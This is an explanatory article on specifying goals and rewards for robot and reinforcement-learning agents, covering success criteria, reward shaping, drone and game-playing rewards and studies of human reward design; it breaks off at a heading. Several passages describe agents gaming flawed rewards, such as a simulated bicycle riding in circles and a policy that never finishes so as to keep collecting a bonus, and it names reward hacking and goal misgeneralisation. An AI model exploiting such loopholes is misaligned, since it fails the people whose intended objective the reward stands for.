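# Specifying goals for AI agents in continuous, high-dimensional physical environments

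## What does it take to state a goal in the physical world?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts on an environment and receives information back from it. Specifying a goal for an agent means stating what it should bring about, in a form that a computer can use to train the agent or judge its attempts. For a program that plays a board game, the rules already provide most of this specification. For a robot that moves objects around a kitchen or a laboratory, someone has to write the specification by hand or collect data from which a computer can learn it. The robot's environment is continuous, meaning that positions, angles and forces vary smoothly, and high-dimensional, meaning that it takes many numbers to describe at any one moment. Roboticists care about goal specification because a badly stated goal wastes training, and AI safety researchers care because a capable agent may be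 very effective at carrying out such a goal.

Chess is a useful starting point because its rules define the goal completely. FIDE, the international chess federation, defines each player's objective as attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. Under Article 5 of FIDE's rules, checkmate wins the game, and the game is drawn if there is a stalemate or a position from which neither side could ever give mate. If a player resigns when the opponent could not have mated by any series of legal moves, the game is also a draw.

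Anyone who applies these conditions to a finished game gets the same answer, without needing a list of every possible final position. Such a list would be impractical, since *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the number of chess states at about 10<sup>47</sup>. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, relied on this agreement about results when they trained DeepMind's program AlphaZero. The program learned from games against itself, and its reward expressed the goal directly, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

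*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, makes the same point about chess and contrasts it with complex domains, where there may be infinitely many states and nobody could assign a reward to each. The number of states cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody could go through the 10<sup>47</sup> positions in chess either. Chess also has a short rule that settles every case and a state that a program can read without error, and the goal of having a mug on a shelf comes with neither.

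### A robot, a mug and some vocabulary

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put a mug on a shelf. The **state** is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next, including the arm's position and speed, the mug's position, and how slippery its handle is. (In chess, too, the state includes more than the current positions of the pieces. Earlier repetitions of a position can decide a draw, so AlphaZero's input included a count of them.) An **observation** is what the robot's sensors report, usually only part of the state. An **action** is a command, such as a target angle for each joint. The **policy** is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions.

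A **reward function** gives a number to each step or outcome. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so as to make the expected total of these numbers large. The total is the **return**, and researchers usually discount later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this standard definition and notes that γ can equal 1 in tasks that end. The discount is part of the goal. Suppose the robot earns 1 when the mug is in place and 0 before that, with γ = 0.99. Finishing at step 100 gives a return of about 0.37, and finishing at step 200 gives about 0.14. Whoever chose this γ has therefore expressed a preference for speed over care, perhaps without meaning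 to.

The **dimension** of a state is the number of independent quantities needed to describe it. Seven joint angles and seven joint speeds make 14, and the gripper's opening makes 15. The mug adds three numbers for position, three for orientation and six for how fast these are changing, which brings the total to 27. Every other loose object adds another 12. This count still leaves out friction, mass and any liquid moving inside the mug.

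A policy can receive over a million numbers in its observations and still lack some of the few dozen that matter. *Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a simulated biomedical laboratory for robot arms, gives the policy three colour views of 400 by 400 pixels, along with seven joint positions and the state of the gripper. At three numbers per pixel, the images contain 1,440,000 numbers, but most of these depend heavily on the values of neighbouring pixels, and the inputs don't include joint speeds. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact uncertain.

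Textbooks often assume that the observation reveals the whole state, a simplification described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. On a real robot, the agent has to estimate the state, updating its previous estimate with each new action and observation.

### Where "on the shelf" begins and ends

In these terms, "on the shelf" is a region, the set of all states that would count. The rules of chess define exactly which positions are checkmate, but someone has to choose the boundary of "on the shelf" by writing a **success criterion**, the test that decides whether an attempt counts as completed. Published criteria for similar tasks show how much this choice can vary.

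A goal in the physical world has to specify how close to the target counts as success. *RoboMorpher* (2026), a paper on policies that work across different robot bodies, counts a pushed object as delivered when it is within 3 cm of the target along each horizontal axis and within 9° of the right orientation. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) accepts a placed object anywhere within 10 cm, so a mug past the edge of a narrow shelf could still count as placed.

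Requirements for keeping an object upright vary as much. Liu and colleagues let a test tube tilt up to 35° while the arm picks it up, but allow a centrifuge tube only 10° while the arm takes it off a balance. The lifting test in *RoboMorpher* has no tilt limit, so an object can pass while dangling upside down. The object also has to stay lifted for only 15 consecutive steps of the physics simulation, or 0.06 seconds, whereas Liu and colleagues require half a second for the test tube and 1.2 seconds for the centrifuge tube.

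Stating a physical goal also requires deciding which imperfections are acceptable. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, as the controller of two robot arms on 16 household tasks, and published its success criteria in unusual detail. The robot must lift a piece of jelly, lower it and release it without damaging it at any point. A paper cup nested in another need not be centred, but it doesn't count as released if the open gripper still traps it. A hat placed on a rack may still be swinging. In the pouring task, the robot is told to pour from one cup into another until the first is empty, yet the attempt can succeed with only six of the twelve marbles in the receiving cup. That threshold is reasonable, but the instruction doesn't imply it, and someone else could reasonably have chosen a different one.

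For the mug, a designer might require its centre to be within 3 cm of a marked spot, its tilt to be below 10° and the gripper to be clear, all for one second and with nothing broken. A tighter criterion rejects attempts the person would have been happy with, while a looser one accepts attempts they would not. The criterion also leaves the arm's 14 numbers almost unconstrained. The arm can be folded away or leaning on the neighbouring glasses, as long as none of them break.

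Some goals cannot be stated as a region of physical states. One task in Yu and colleagues is to pull a drawer out by another 5 cm and push it back to where it was. The correct final state is the same as the starting state, so a robot that does nothing also ends in the correct state. The criterion therefore has to refer to the path, or the state has to include a record that the robot has already pulled the drawer out.

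### Winning, completing and maintaining

The word "goal" covers at least three different demands here, and a specification that suits one can be wrong for another.

Whether an agent wins depends on its opponent and the rules. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, and lost eight of its 100 games of shogi (Japanese chess) against the program Elmo. These results measure AlphaZero's play relative to those two programs. Similarly, a robot can win a race while driving badly if the others drive worse.

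Completing a task means reaching a region, and the definition involves no opponent. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, records success as soon as the task's condition holds. If the condition doesn't have to hold for any length of time, a robot that places a mug on a shelf still succeeds when the mug slides off a second later. That may be acceptable for pressing a bell, but it plainly isn't for placing a mug.

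Maintaining means staying in a region, for example by carrying a full mug level across a room or keeping a shelf tidy. Such tasks may have no natural end, and *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines their return as a discounted sum because an endless series of rewards could otherwise add up to infinity. With a reward of 1 for every step inside the region and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy can collect at most 100, and one step outside reduces that total by at most 1. That loss is reasonable for a slight wobble but far too small for a step that spills the coffee, so rewarding each level step does not express "never spill".

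Two tasks that look almost alike can differ in when the goal must be met. In *ForceBench* (2026), which tests how robots use force, turning a stove knob counts only if the knob is at the correct angle in the recorded final state, even if it passed through that angle earlier. In another of its knob tasks, success is latched, so the attempt succeeds once the knob crosses the threshold, whatever the knob does afterwards. The formal goal for "Put the mug on the shelf" requires the mug to reach the shelf and stay there for a second, but the person probably wants it to still be there in the morning.

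Designers must still convert each kind of goal into rewards that a policy can learn from, and they sometimes add rewards for progress toward the goal (reward shaping).

### Three gaps

A robot can fail to do what a person wants because the stated goal omits a requirement, its sensors cannot measure whether the goal is met, or its policy carries out the task poorly. These failures need different fixes, since better sensors will not supply a missing requirement and clearer wording will not improve a poor policy.

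The *intention gap* is the difference between the intended objective and the written specification. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that real tasks, unlike games, do not come with a reward function, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. People leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Gao and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. Perfect washing motions do not establish that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. Van Roy adds that the user may divide the world into different states than the designer does. A chipped mug from a grandmother is not interchangeable with a new one to its owner, but a specification written in object positions does not distinguish them.

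The *measurement gap* is the difference between what a specification refers to and what sensors can measure. The lifting test in *RoboMorpher* requires each finger to press on the object with at least 0.5 newtons, through its inner surface, to a tolerance of 2 mm. A simulator can read those quantities from its own variables. The real arms that Yu and colleagues used have no dedicated contact-force sensors, so they could not run the test on them directly and judged the real trials from video. The requirement not to damage an orange segment therefore became two tests: no structural damage in simulation, and no visible crushing in reality. A segment bruised on its underside could pass the second test. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* defines a grasp in simulation as the wrist being within 20 cm of the object and the gripper touching it for about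 a second. Distance and contact were hard to measure automatically on the real robot, so people looked to see whether the gripper held the object securely, which is arguably a better criterion but a different one.

The *learning gap* lies between the reward and the behaviour that training produces. Leike and colleagues draw a related distinction between aligning a reward model (a trained model that scores behaviour) and aligning the policy. A robot can have a good success criterion and still drop the mug. Liu and colleagues illustrate this fairly clearly, although their policies learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by maximising a reward. They replayed 30 human demonstrations per task with variations, kept the replays that passed the success criterion, and trained several policies on the result. Two were vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn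 camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Average success rose from 40.4% to 71.8% for SmolVLA, but only from 37.3% to 44.1% for π0. Both had the same tasks and criteria, so the difference came from the models and their training.

Most failures of this last sort happen because the policy is incompetent, but the more worrying ones happen when a policy competently does the wrong thing. It may gain reward in a way that fails the intended objective (reward hacking), usually by exploiting a flaw in what someone wrote or measured. Or it may learn a goal that agreed with the reward during training but differs from it in other situations (goal misgeneralisation).

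### What board games had that kitchens lack

In chess there is almost no intention gap, because the rules define the objective. An exception is a parent who wants to give a child an enjoyable game, since the rules don't define that objective. The other two gaps are also smaller in chess, for reasons that have more to do with the environment.

In a board game such as chess, both players see every piece, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) calls perfect information. Hidden information makes play harder, but it doesn't necessarily make the goal vague. The article reports that the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days, without seeing their cards. Poker can have an exact result because a person or program has access to all the cards when the hand is over. In a kitchen, nobody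 has such a complete record, and images from the cameras that guide the robot are often the only evidence of whether it succeeded.

The other is a perfect simulator. A computer that applies the rules of chess reproduces the game exactly, and can tell when a game is over and who won. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games of self-play, each of which ended with a correct score. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated results had come from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". She said that simulations for robots missed the details of contact between surfaces, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap needed real experience.

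Simulators have improved since 2018, and because a simulator holds the exact position of every object, the designer can again check automatically whether a goal was met. The remaining doubt is whether the simulated mug behaves like the real one. Yu and colleagues weighed their objects, adjusted friction to match observed sliding, and ran each task three times in simulation and three times in reality. On ten of the 16 tasks the number of successes was identical, which they take as support for testing in simulation. That support is weaker than it sounds, because on all ten GPT-6 Astra either failed every trial in both settings or passed every trial in both. On each of the six tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the two counts differed by one. These results show that the simulator can distinguish easy tasks from very hard ones, but with only three trials per setting, they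 don't establish how well it handles borderline attempts, where the result depends on exactly where the success criterion draws the line.

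## How are winning and task completion turned into a reward?

The reward in the earlier mug example, 1 when the mug is in place and 0 before that, is a **sparse reward**. It is attractive because a policy can earn it only by meeting the success criterion. But a robot making random movements may never get a mug onto a shelf, and until it does, every attempt scores the same. Most current algorithms explore by making small random changes to individual actions. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that finding a reward this way can take time exponential in the length of the task.

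Designers therefore usually add a **dense reward**, given at every step for apparent progress, such as bringing the gripper closer to the mug. The total reward then reflects both the designer's goal and the designer's guess about how to reach it. Training increases this total, regardless of which part the increase comes from.

### A bonus that pays for going in circles

Suppose a robot stands two steps from its target. Reaching the target earns 10 and ends the attempt. To help it learn, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the robot closer, and charges nothing for a step away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking straight to the target gives

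1 + 0.99 × (1 + 10) = 11.89

The robot could instead step forward, step back, and repeat this forever. It would earn 1 on every second step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25

Under this reward, going back and forth is worth more than four times as much as arriving.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a policy to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The policy learned to ride in circles near the starting point, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that faced the goal and not penalised on the rest.

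The obvious repair is to charge for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how large the charge should be. The designer first chooses a potential, Φ, which gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the target. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

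F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding up these bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with the usual discounting, gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. If the path goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero. If the attempt ends, the designer can make this term zero by giving every ending state a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

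In the example, with Φ equal to minus the number of steps to the target, a step from distance 2 to distance 1 earns 1.01 and the step back loses 0.98. Going back and forth forever now has a total value of 2, and walking straight to the target has a total value of 11.90. The gap of 9.90 is the same as without the bonus, when the two policies would earn 0 and 9.90.

The potential must be reset to zero when an attempt ends, a condition that is easy to miss. Suppose the potential rises from 0 far from the target to 5 beside it, and a crash ends the attempt without resetting it. A robot that crashes beside the target then keeps almost all of the 5, while one that crashes far away keeps nothing, so the bonus affects which policy is best.

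Ng and his co-authors also proved that if the designer assumes nothing else about the environment, no other kind of added reward can guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) restates this result.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem concerns the best policy, but training may end with a much worse one. A poor potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much harder to find. In a U-shaped maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a poor basis for the potential because it penalizes the robot for walking around the wall.

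*Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) derives the potential from a simplified map instead. A person describes the continuous environment as a grid of cells or a set of connected rooms, and a standard route-finding algorithm computes the length of the shortest route to the goal on that map. The potential is minus that length. In one simulated task, the robot must fetch a key and open a locked door. Because the map includes the key, moving away from the goal to pick it up counts as progress. The original reward for these tasks was given only once, after hundreds of steps. Jewett and Saisubramanian report that their method, which also gives the policy the next cell or room as a subgoal, learned from fewer attempts than earlier methods. They argue that even a very inaccurate map would do no harm in the limit of endless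 training, which no real project reaches.

### Keeping the destination and giving up the route

Potential-based shaping can also give little guidance early in training. Schubert and his co-authors show this with an agent that must move right to a flag and grab it. They give the flag's position a potential of 0.5 and suppose that the agent has tried only always going right and always going left, without ever grabbing the flag. In the discounted total, the later penalties cancel the bonus for reaching the flag, so the estimated values at the starting position are the same for both directions.

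Their alternative gives a reward of 0.5 for every step spent at the flag without grabbing it, and 1 for grabbing it. The same two attempts are now enough to tell that right is better than left. This reward doesn't have the potential-based form, so the best policy may change, but a weaker guarantee still holds. They define the *optimal final volume* as the smallest set of states that the best policy is certain to occupy after some finite time. A shaped reward preserves this volume if the new best policy also ends up inside it, whatever route it takes.

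The proof rests on a comparison between staying out and going in. Suppose each step inside the target region pays 1 and each step outside pays somewhere between 0 and Δ, which is less than 1. A policy that stays outside forever earns at most Δ/(1 − γ). A policy that gets inside by step t₀ and stays there earns at least γ<sup>t₀−1</sup>/(1 − γ). Going in is certain to be better when

γ > Δ<sup>1/(t₀−1)</sup>

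With Δ = 0.5 and a target that takes 100 steps to reach, γ must exceed about 0.993. A larger bonus or a longer task raises this minimum toward 1.

This guarantee holds only if the robot can stay in the region and collect a reward of 1 at every step, which suits a goal of maintaining a state. It fails if success ends the attempt with a single reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, waiting just outside the region for 0.5 per step gives a discounted return of 50, so the robot maximizes its return by never finishing.

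Schubert and colleagues accepted a weaker guarantee and got faster learning on a simulated pushing task with a ten-dimensional state. The robot had to push a box to within a set distance of a target, and its arm moved at random in 10% of time steps. The shaped reward rose as the arm and box got further along a rough plan. After about 300 attempts, some of the policies trained this way succeeded consistently, while none did with potential-based shaping from the same plan or with no shaping. Consistent success in only some policies is a fairly modest result, but 300 attempts is very few for reinforcement learning.

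The guarantee covers only where the robot ends up. If the fastest route to the shelf knocks over a glass, and broken glasses don't affect the final volume, the shaped reward may favour that route even when the original reward did not. The guarantee also does not help with the earlier drawer task unless the state records that the drawer has been open.

### A racing drone's reward, term by term

Rewards for real robots usually combine a reward for progress with several penalties. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, published every reward term used to train a drone that won an international race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drone flies through a series of square gates using one camera and a motion sensor. Its policy, a small neural network trained entirely in simulation, sets the four motor commands directly. The team trained several versions and named each after its fastest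 real-world time for two laps, in seconds. The weights below are for M23, the slowest and most reliable version, and apply at each simulated step of 0.01 seconds.

| Term | What it measures | Weight in M23 | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | metres gained on the next gate, capped at a speed of 10 m/s | +1 | hovering, retreating, reckless speed |
| Gate | a fixed bonus for passing through | +1.5 | flying up to a gate and missing it |
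| Offset | metres from the gate's centre when crossing | −1.5 | clipping the frame |
| Turning rate | angular speed, squared | −0.001 | violent spinning |
| Perception | angle between the camera's axis and the next gate, if over 60° | −0.01 | looking away from the gate |
| Motor change | sudden jumps in motor commands | 0 | overheating the motors |
| Low command | motor commands below half power | 0 | switching motors between extremes |
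| Crash | a fixed penalty for a collision | −10 | crashing |

Each term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its typical value. At the capped speed, the progress reward is 0.1 per step. Turning at 10 radians per second, or about one and a half turns per second, incurs a penalty of 0.001 × 10² = 0.1, which cancels the progress reward. Looking just over 60° away from the gate incurs a penalty of about 0.01, a tenth of the progress reward. Doubling the turning penalty would therefore affect behaviour far more than doubling the perception penalty.

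The progress term avoids the bicycle's problem because retreating loses as much reward as advancing gains. The cap applies only to advances, so a drone that flew forward at 20 m/s and backed away at the same speed would lose reward on each round trip. The term isn't exactly potential-based, since it leaves out the discount factor. The drone also had no separate sparse reward for winning, so a theorem about preserving the optimal policy for such a reward would not apply. Without the cap, progress towards each gate adds up to roughly the same number of metres however long the drone takes, so the preference for speed has to come from discounting or from fitting more gates into a limited time.

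Two of the penalties make up for things the simulator left out. In simulation, the policy receives the drone's exact position, so it gains nothing by looking at the gates. The real drone works out its position from camera images of the gates and loses track of its position if it looks elsewhere. Bahnam and colleagues say that training vision and control separately made an explicit penalty for looking away from the gates more necessary. They added the motor-change penalty after an early policy overheated the motors by repeatedly switching them between minimum and maximum. They had also tried the low-command penalty for this problem but found the motor-change penalty more effective. M23 needed neither, while the two fastest versions, M16 and M17, used the motor-change penalty.

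M23 also built caution into its definition of a crash. The real gates have openings 1.5 metres wide, but M23 trained with openings of 0.4 metres. The simulated drone is a point with no width, so the smaller opening allows for the real drone's body and leaves a margin for error. Raising the offset penalty could have had a similar effect, but a penalty only slightly reduces the reward for a bad crossing, while a narrow opening makes it end the attempt.

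M16, the fastest version, started from M17's trained network and was trained further with different reward weights. Its listed weight for progress is 0, which would leave the bonus for passing gates as its only positive reward. It seems sensible to use a dense progress reward to teach the drone to get through the course, then a sparser reward to shape how it flies, since by then it no longer needs help finding the gates.

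### What stood in for winning

None of these terms involves an opponent. The drone trained alone and was rewarded for fast, safe flight as a proxy for winning. How well that proxy worked depended on the event.

The main event in Abu Dhabi counted each team's fastest two laps within 15 minutes, so a crash did little harm as long as another flight finished. M17 won the event even though it succeeded in only five of its seven flights. M23 had an 88.4% success rate over 43 flights but was about six seconds slower. The reward had not determined how much risk to take, so the team decided this when it chose which version to fly.

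In the knockout event, the drones raced human pilots head to head, and the team's drone beat three world champions in a row. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. The published results include no times for its human opponents in those two races, or for anyone in the final. The best human time elsewhere in the knockout results was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster, but the three wins are little evidence of how it would race against a person flying close beside it.

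In the four-drone race, the team's drone took off first, caught up with slower drones that it couldn't detect, flew into one of them, and finished third. The reward used speed as a stand-in for winning and had no term for other drones, which was close enough when the drone was well ahead of its opponent.

Earlier drones relied on a similar substitute. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift, which won several real races against each of three human champions. Bahnam and colleagues list Swift among the systems rewarded for progress towards the next gate. Swift raced on an indoor track, and its developers used motion capture in training. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena with motion capture and was competitive with a champion in an arena without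 it.

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained Gran Turismo Sophy to race in a realistic driving game. Its reward rose with progress along the track and fell when it left the track, hit walls or let its tyres slip. To account for opponents, the reward also included a passing term that rose when Sophy gained ground on a nearby car and fell when it lost ground, so Sophy could not gain reward by letting a car past and overtaking it again.

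Driving fairly was the harder part. A car can gain places by pushing others off the track, and human stewards judge who is to blame for a collision partly by custom. The game can detect contact exactly, but it has no variable for blame. The team used separate penalties for any collision, for running into the car ahead, and for collisions that broke their written approximation of racing etiquette. The penalty for any collision applied even when the other driver was at fault, so it also discouraged some legitimate racing. Sophy's team lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, and won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. Points for finishing positions decided both contests, but Sophy had trained on progress, passing and penalties.

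The rules of table tennis define winning exactly, so a robot could in principle earn a reward of 1 for each point won. Sony AI's robot arm, Ace, instead learned to return balls in nine ways, combining three directions with three kinds of spin. During a match, it draws on these skills to make its play varied and hard to predict, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). For serves, the team searched in simulation for motions with competitive qualities such as high spin and speed. People still decided by hand what a good shot was, although Peter Dürr, one of the researchers, told The Durango Herald, "There's no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis." *From Hitter to Player* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that play table tennis, also treats hitting the ball and choosing a strategy as separate problems.

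Faster opponents left Ace less time to react, so the team added a reward for moving early. It increases with the arm's dexterity at the moment of the hit and with the time between the ball's bounce and the hit, and it decreases with how far the robot's base moves in that time. A robot that waits for the bounce and then lunges therefore gets little reward. On its own, the term would also reward hitting the ball as late as possible, which gives the opponent more time to recover, so it needs to be combined with other rewards for a good return.

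In April 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. Between February and April 2026, after changes to its training, simulator and hardware, it beat seven of eight professionals at least once. In sessions with outside umpires, it won every match against two leading women, Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano, but half of its matches against one man and a third of those against another. All eight were facing Ace for the first time. Hirano said she couldn't use her usual mind games against it, and a player with more practice against the robot might find other ways to win. The reward for moving early contributed to these results, but Sony AI made so many changes at once that the size of its contribution is unknown.

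### How well do people write rewards?

Simple checks can reveal mistakes in reward functions designed by experts. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) wrote eight sanity checks, applied them to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of them. They checked whether added bonuses could change the best policy, whether the reward ranked outcomes as people would, how much risk it would encourage, and whether it had loopholes a policy could learn to exploit. They also looked for missing or redundant considerations, trial-and-error design, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

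Their check on risk uses only three outcomes, a successful trip, a crash and staying parked, to find how likely a crash would have to be before staying parked had the higher expected reward. We can apply the same check to M23 at a gate 10 metres away, ignoring discounting and the smaller penalties. Passing the gate earns 10 for progress and 1.5 for the gate, and hovering earns 0. Crashing into the frame earns almost 10 for the approach and loses 10 for the crash, for a total of about 0. For this one gate, flying therefore has a higher expected reward than hovering unless a crash is practically certain. If the gate is further away, even a certain crash earns more than hovering.

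That is reasonable for a racing drone, because a drone that hovers loses the race just as one that crashes does. A crash also ends the training attempt and forfeits any reward from later gates, so a policy that can fly safely still has an incentive to do so. The same ratio of rewards would be unacceptable in a car with passengers. The severity of a penalty of 10 depends on how much reward the agent can collect before it crashes, so it can't be judged from the list of weights alone.

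*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without technical training do better when they can state a goal instead of assigning numbers. The study used three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. Fifteen people watched videos of a behaviour and tried to specify it both as a goal and as a reward. They specified the goal by choosing the facts that should be true at the end, and the reward by filling in a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts held. A program then computed the best behaviour under each reward and compared it with the video.

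Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include something that was no longer true at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had already put it down. People were describing what the robot did, but a goal can include only facts that are true at the end. A table of rewards can give points for actions such as picking up the suitcase.

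This result doesn't show that rewards are easier to write. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to highlight facts that became false, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right, a difference of one answer in fifteen. In another version, where people gave points for facts alone, both figures were 67%. The first study had mainly found that people misunderstood what counted as a goal. Participants also took longer to write a reward (149 seconds on average) than a goal (82 seconds). They rated the workload higher for rewards, and most said goals were easier. Other participants, asked to predict behaviour from a correct specification, were right more than 90% of the time with either kind.

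Rani and colleagues also argue that rewards can express more than goals can. They point out that if a goal's solution is the shortest plan, a detour can never be the solution, while some reward always makes the detour one of the best behaviours. Their proof uses a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. This satisfies the definition but wouldn't help someone who wanted the detour.

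In *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, Zhao and Campos (2021) propose a language close to English for stating goals, and a program that turns each statement into a dense reward. They want to spare users the resource-intensive cycle of writing a reward, training on it and rewriting it. They call this cycle "reward function hacking", which is different from reward hacking in the usual sense. A language model given instructions still has to translate them into a goal or a reward, and the instructions may leave out something it needs.

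The study by Rani and colleagues probably shows how well people can specify rewards under favourable conditions. Each task had only six or seven true-or-false facts, and participants could see the whole list. Nobody supplies such a list for a physical task like putting a mug on a shelf. Participants were also copying a behaviour from a video, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. The program that judged their rewards found the best behaviour exactly, so failed training couldn't confuse the result. Even so, about a third of the specifications in the two follow-up versions were wrong.

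## What do size and dimension do to a specification?

Adding dimensions to a robot's world causes three problems. The goal becomes harder to find, because a policy has to reach it before it can learn anything from a sparse reward. The specification becomes harder to complete, because there are more things that people might care about and the designer might forget. It also becomes harder to check, because nobody can compare it with the intended objective in every state. These problems are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one often does nothing for the others. For example, a robot that explores more efficiently will find a shelf sooner, but it will still have no reason to avoid the glasses in front of the shelf if the specification leaves them out.

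### Finding the goal by chance

A tolerance that sounds generous for each quantity can be extremely strict overall. Suppose success requires each of d quantities to fall within a range covering 5% of its possible values. If the quantities vary independently and the robot reaches a state at random, its chance of success is 0.05<sup>d</sup>. The chance is 5% for one quantity, 1 in 8,000 for the three coordinates of a mug's position, and 1 in 64 million if the mug's three angles also matter. At ten seconds per attempt, 8,000 attempts take about 22 hours and 64 million take about 20 years.

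Real exploration isn't uniform. A robot that moves at random stays mostly near its starting point, so it may find a nearby goal much sooner than these figures suggest and a distant one much later. Task length is a separate source of difficulty, and the exponential increase that Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe occurs even when the state has few dimensions.

Better exploration has limited benefit in high dimensions. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) explains that algorithms that seek out rarely visited states can learn in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states, but in the worst case they still have to visit every state at least once. Cutting each axis into 20 intervals gives 8,000 cells in three dimensions and 64 million in six, so even a learning time proportional to the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension.

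Gupta and colleagues then worked out how much a hint can reduce this search. The hint is an estimate of each state's value, the most reward a policy could still collect from there. The estimate may be wrong, but multiplying it by some factor β must never give less than the true value. Their algorithm uses the hint to shrink the exploration bonus for unpromising states and to cap how valuable any state could be. Once the capped estimate for an action falls below the value of the best alternative, the algorithm stops choosing that action and soon stops visiting states it could reach only through it. The remaining states form the *effective state space*. In their bound on the reward lost during learning, the term that grows fastest with the number of attempts depends mainly on the size of this smaller space.

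They tested the algorithm in small simulated mazes. In a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies to the left, the hint lets the agent ignore the right-hand side. The algorithm learned much faster there with the hint than without it. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, which has no wrong half to rule out. Hints with a β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, while very inaccurate ones slowed learning. These results are encouraging for the use of rough hints, but they made each hint by distorting the correct values, which a designer facing a new task cannot do.

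Halving the search would not help much with 64 million cells. Shaping shortens the search far more when it gives separate information about each quantity. If the robot received a signal whenever any one of the six came into range, it could settle them one at a time, in an average of 20 tries each, or 120 in total. That assumes it can adjust one quantity without disturbing the others, which is roughly true when it holds the mug in a gripper but false when it pushes the mug with a stick. Potential-based shaping can supply such signals without changing the best policy, though Gupta and colleagues say that practitioners rarely limit themselves to it.

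### Learning from the wrong destination

Hindsight relabelling leaves the reward sparse. The policy receives the desired position of the mug as an input, so one network can learn many goals. Suppose the robot aims for spot A and leaves the mug at spot B. The training program stores the attempt as a failure to reach A, then stores it again with B as the goal and gives it the reward for success. In the space of 8,000 cells, 8,000 random placements would produce about one success at any particular spot. After relabelling, all 8,000 are successes at some spot, and the network can learn from them how its movements affect where the mug ends up.

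Relabelling works only if the program can test success for any goal it might substitute, and if experience with one goal helps with similar goals. The robot must also have some effect on the mug. If the arm never touches it, the relabelled attempts only teach the robot to leave the mug where it was. The program also can't relabel a lost race as a won one, because only a win is useful to the designer.

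Relabelling also copies any omission in the goal. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to B, the relabelled attempt still earns the full reward, because the program changes only the target position.

### Leaving something out

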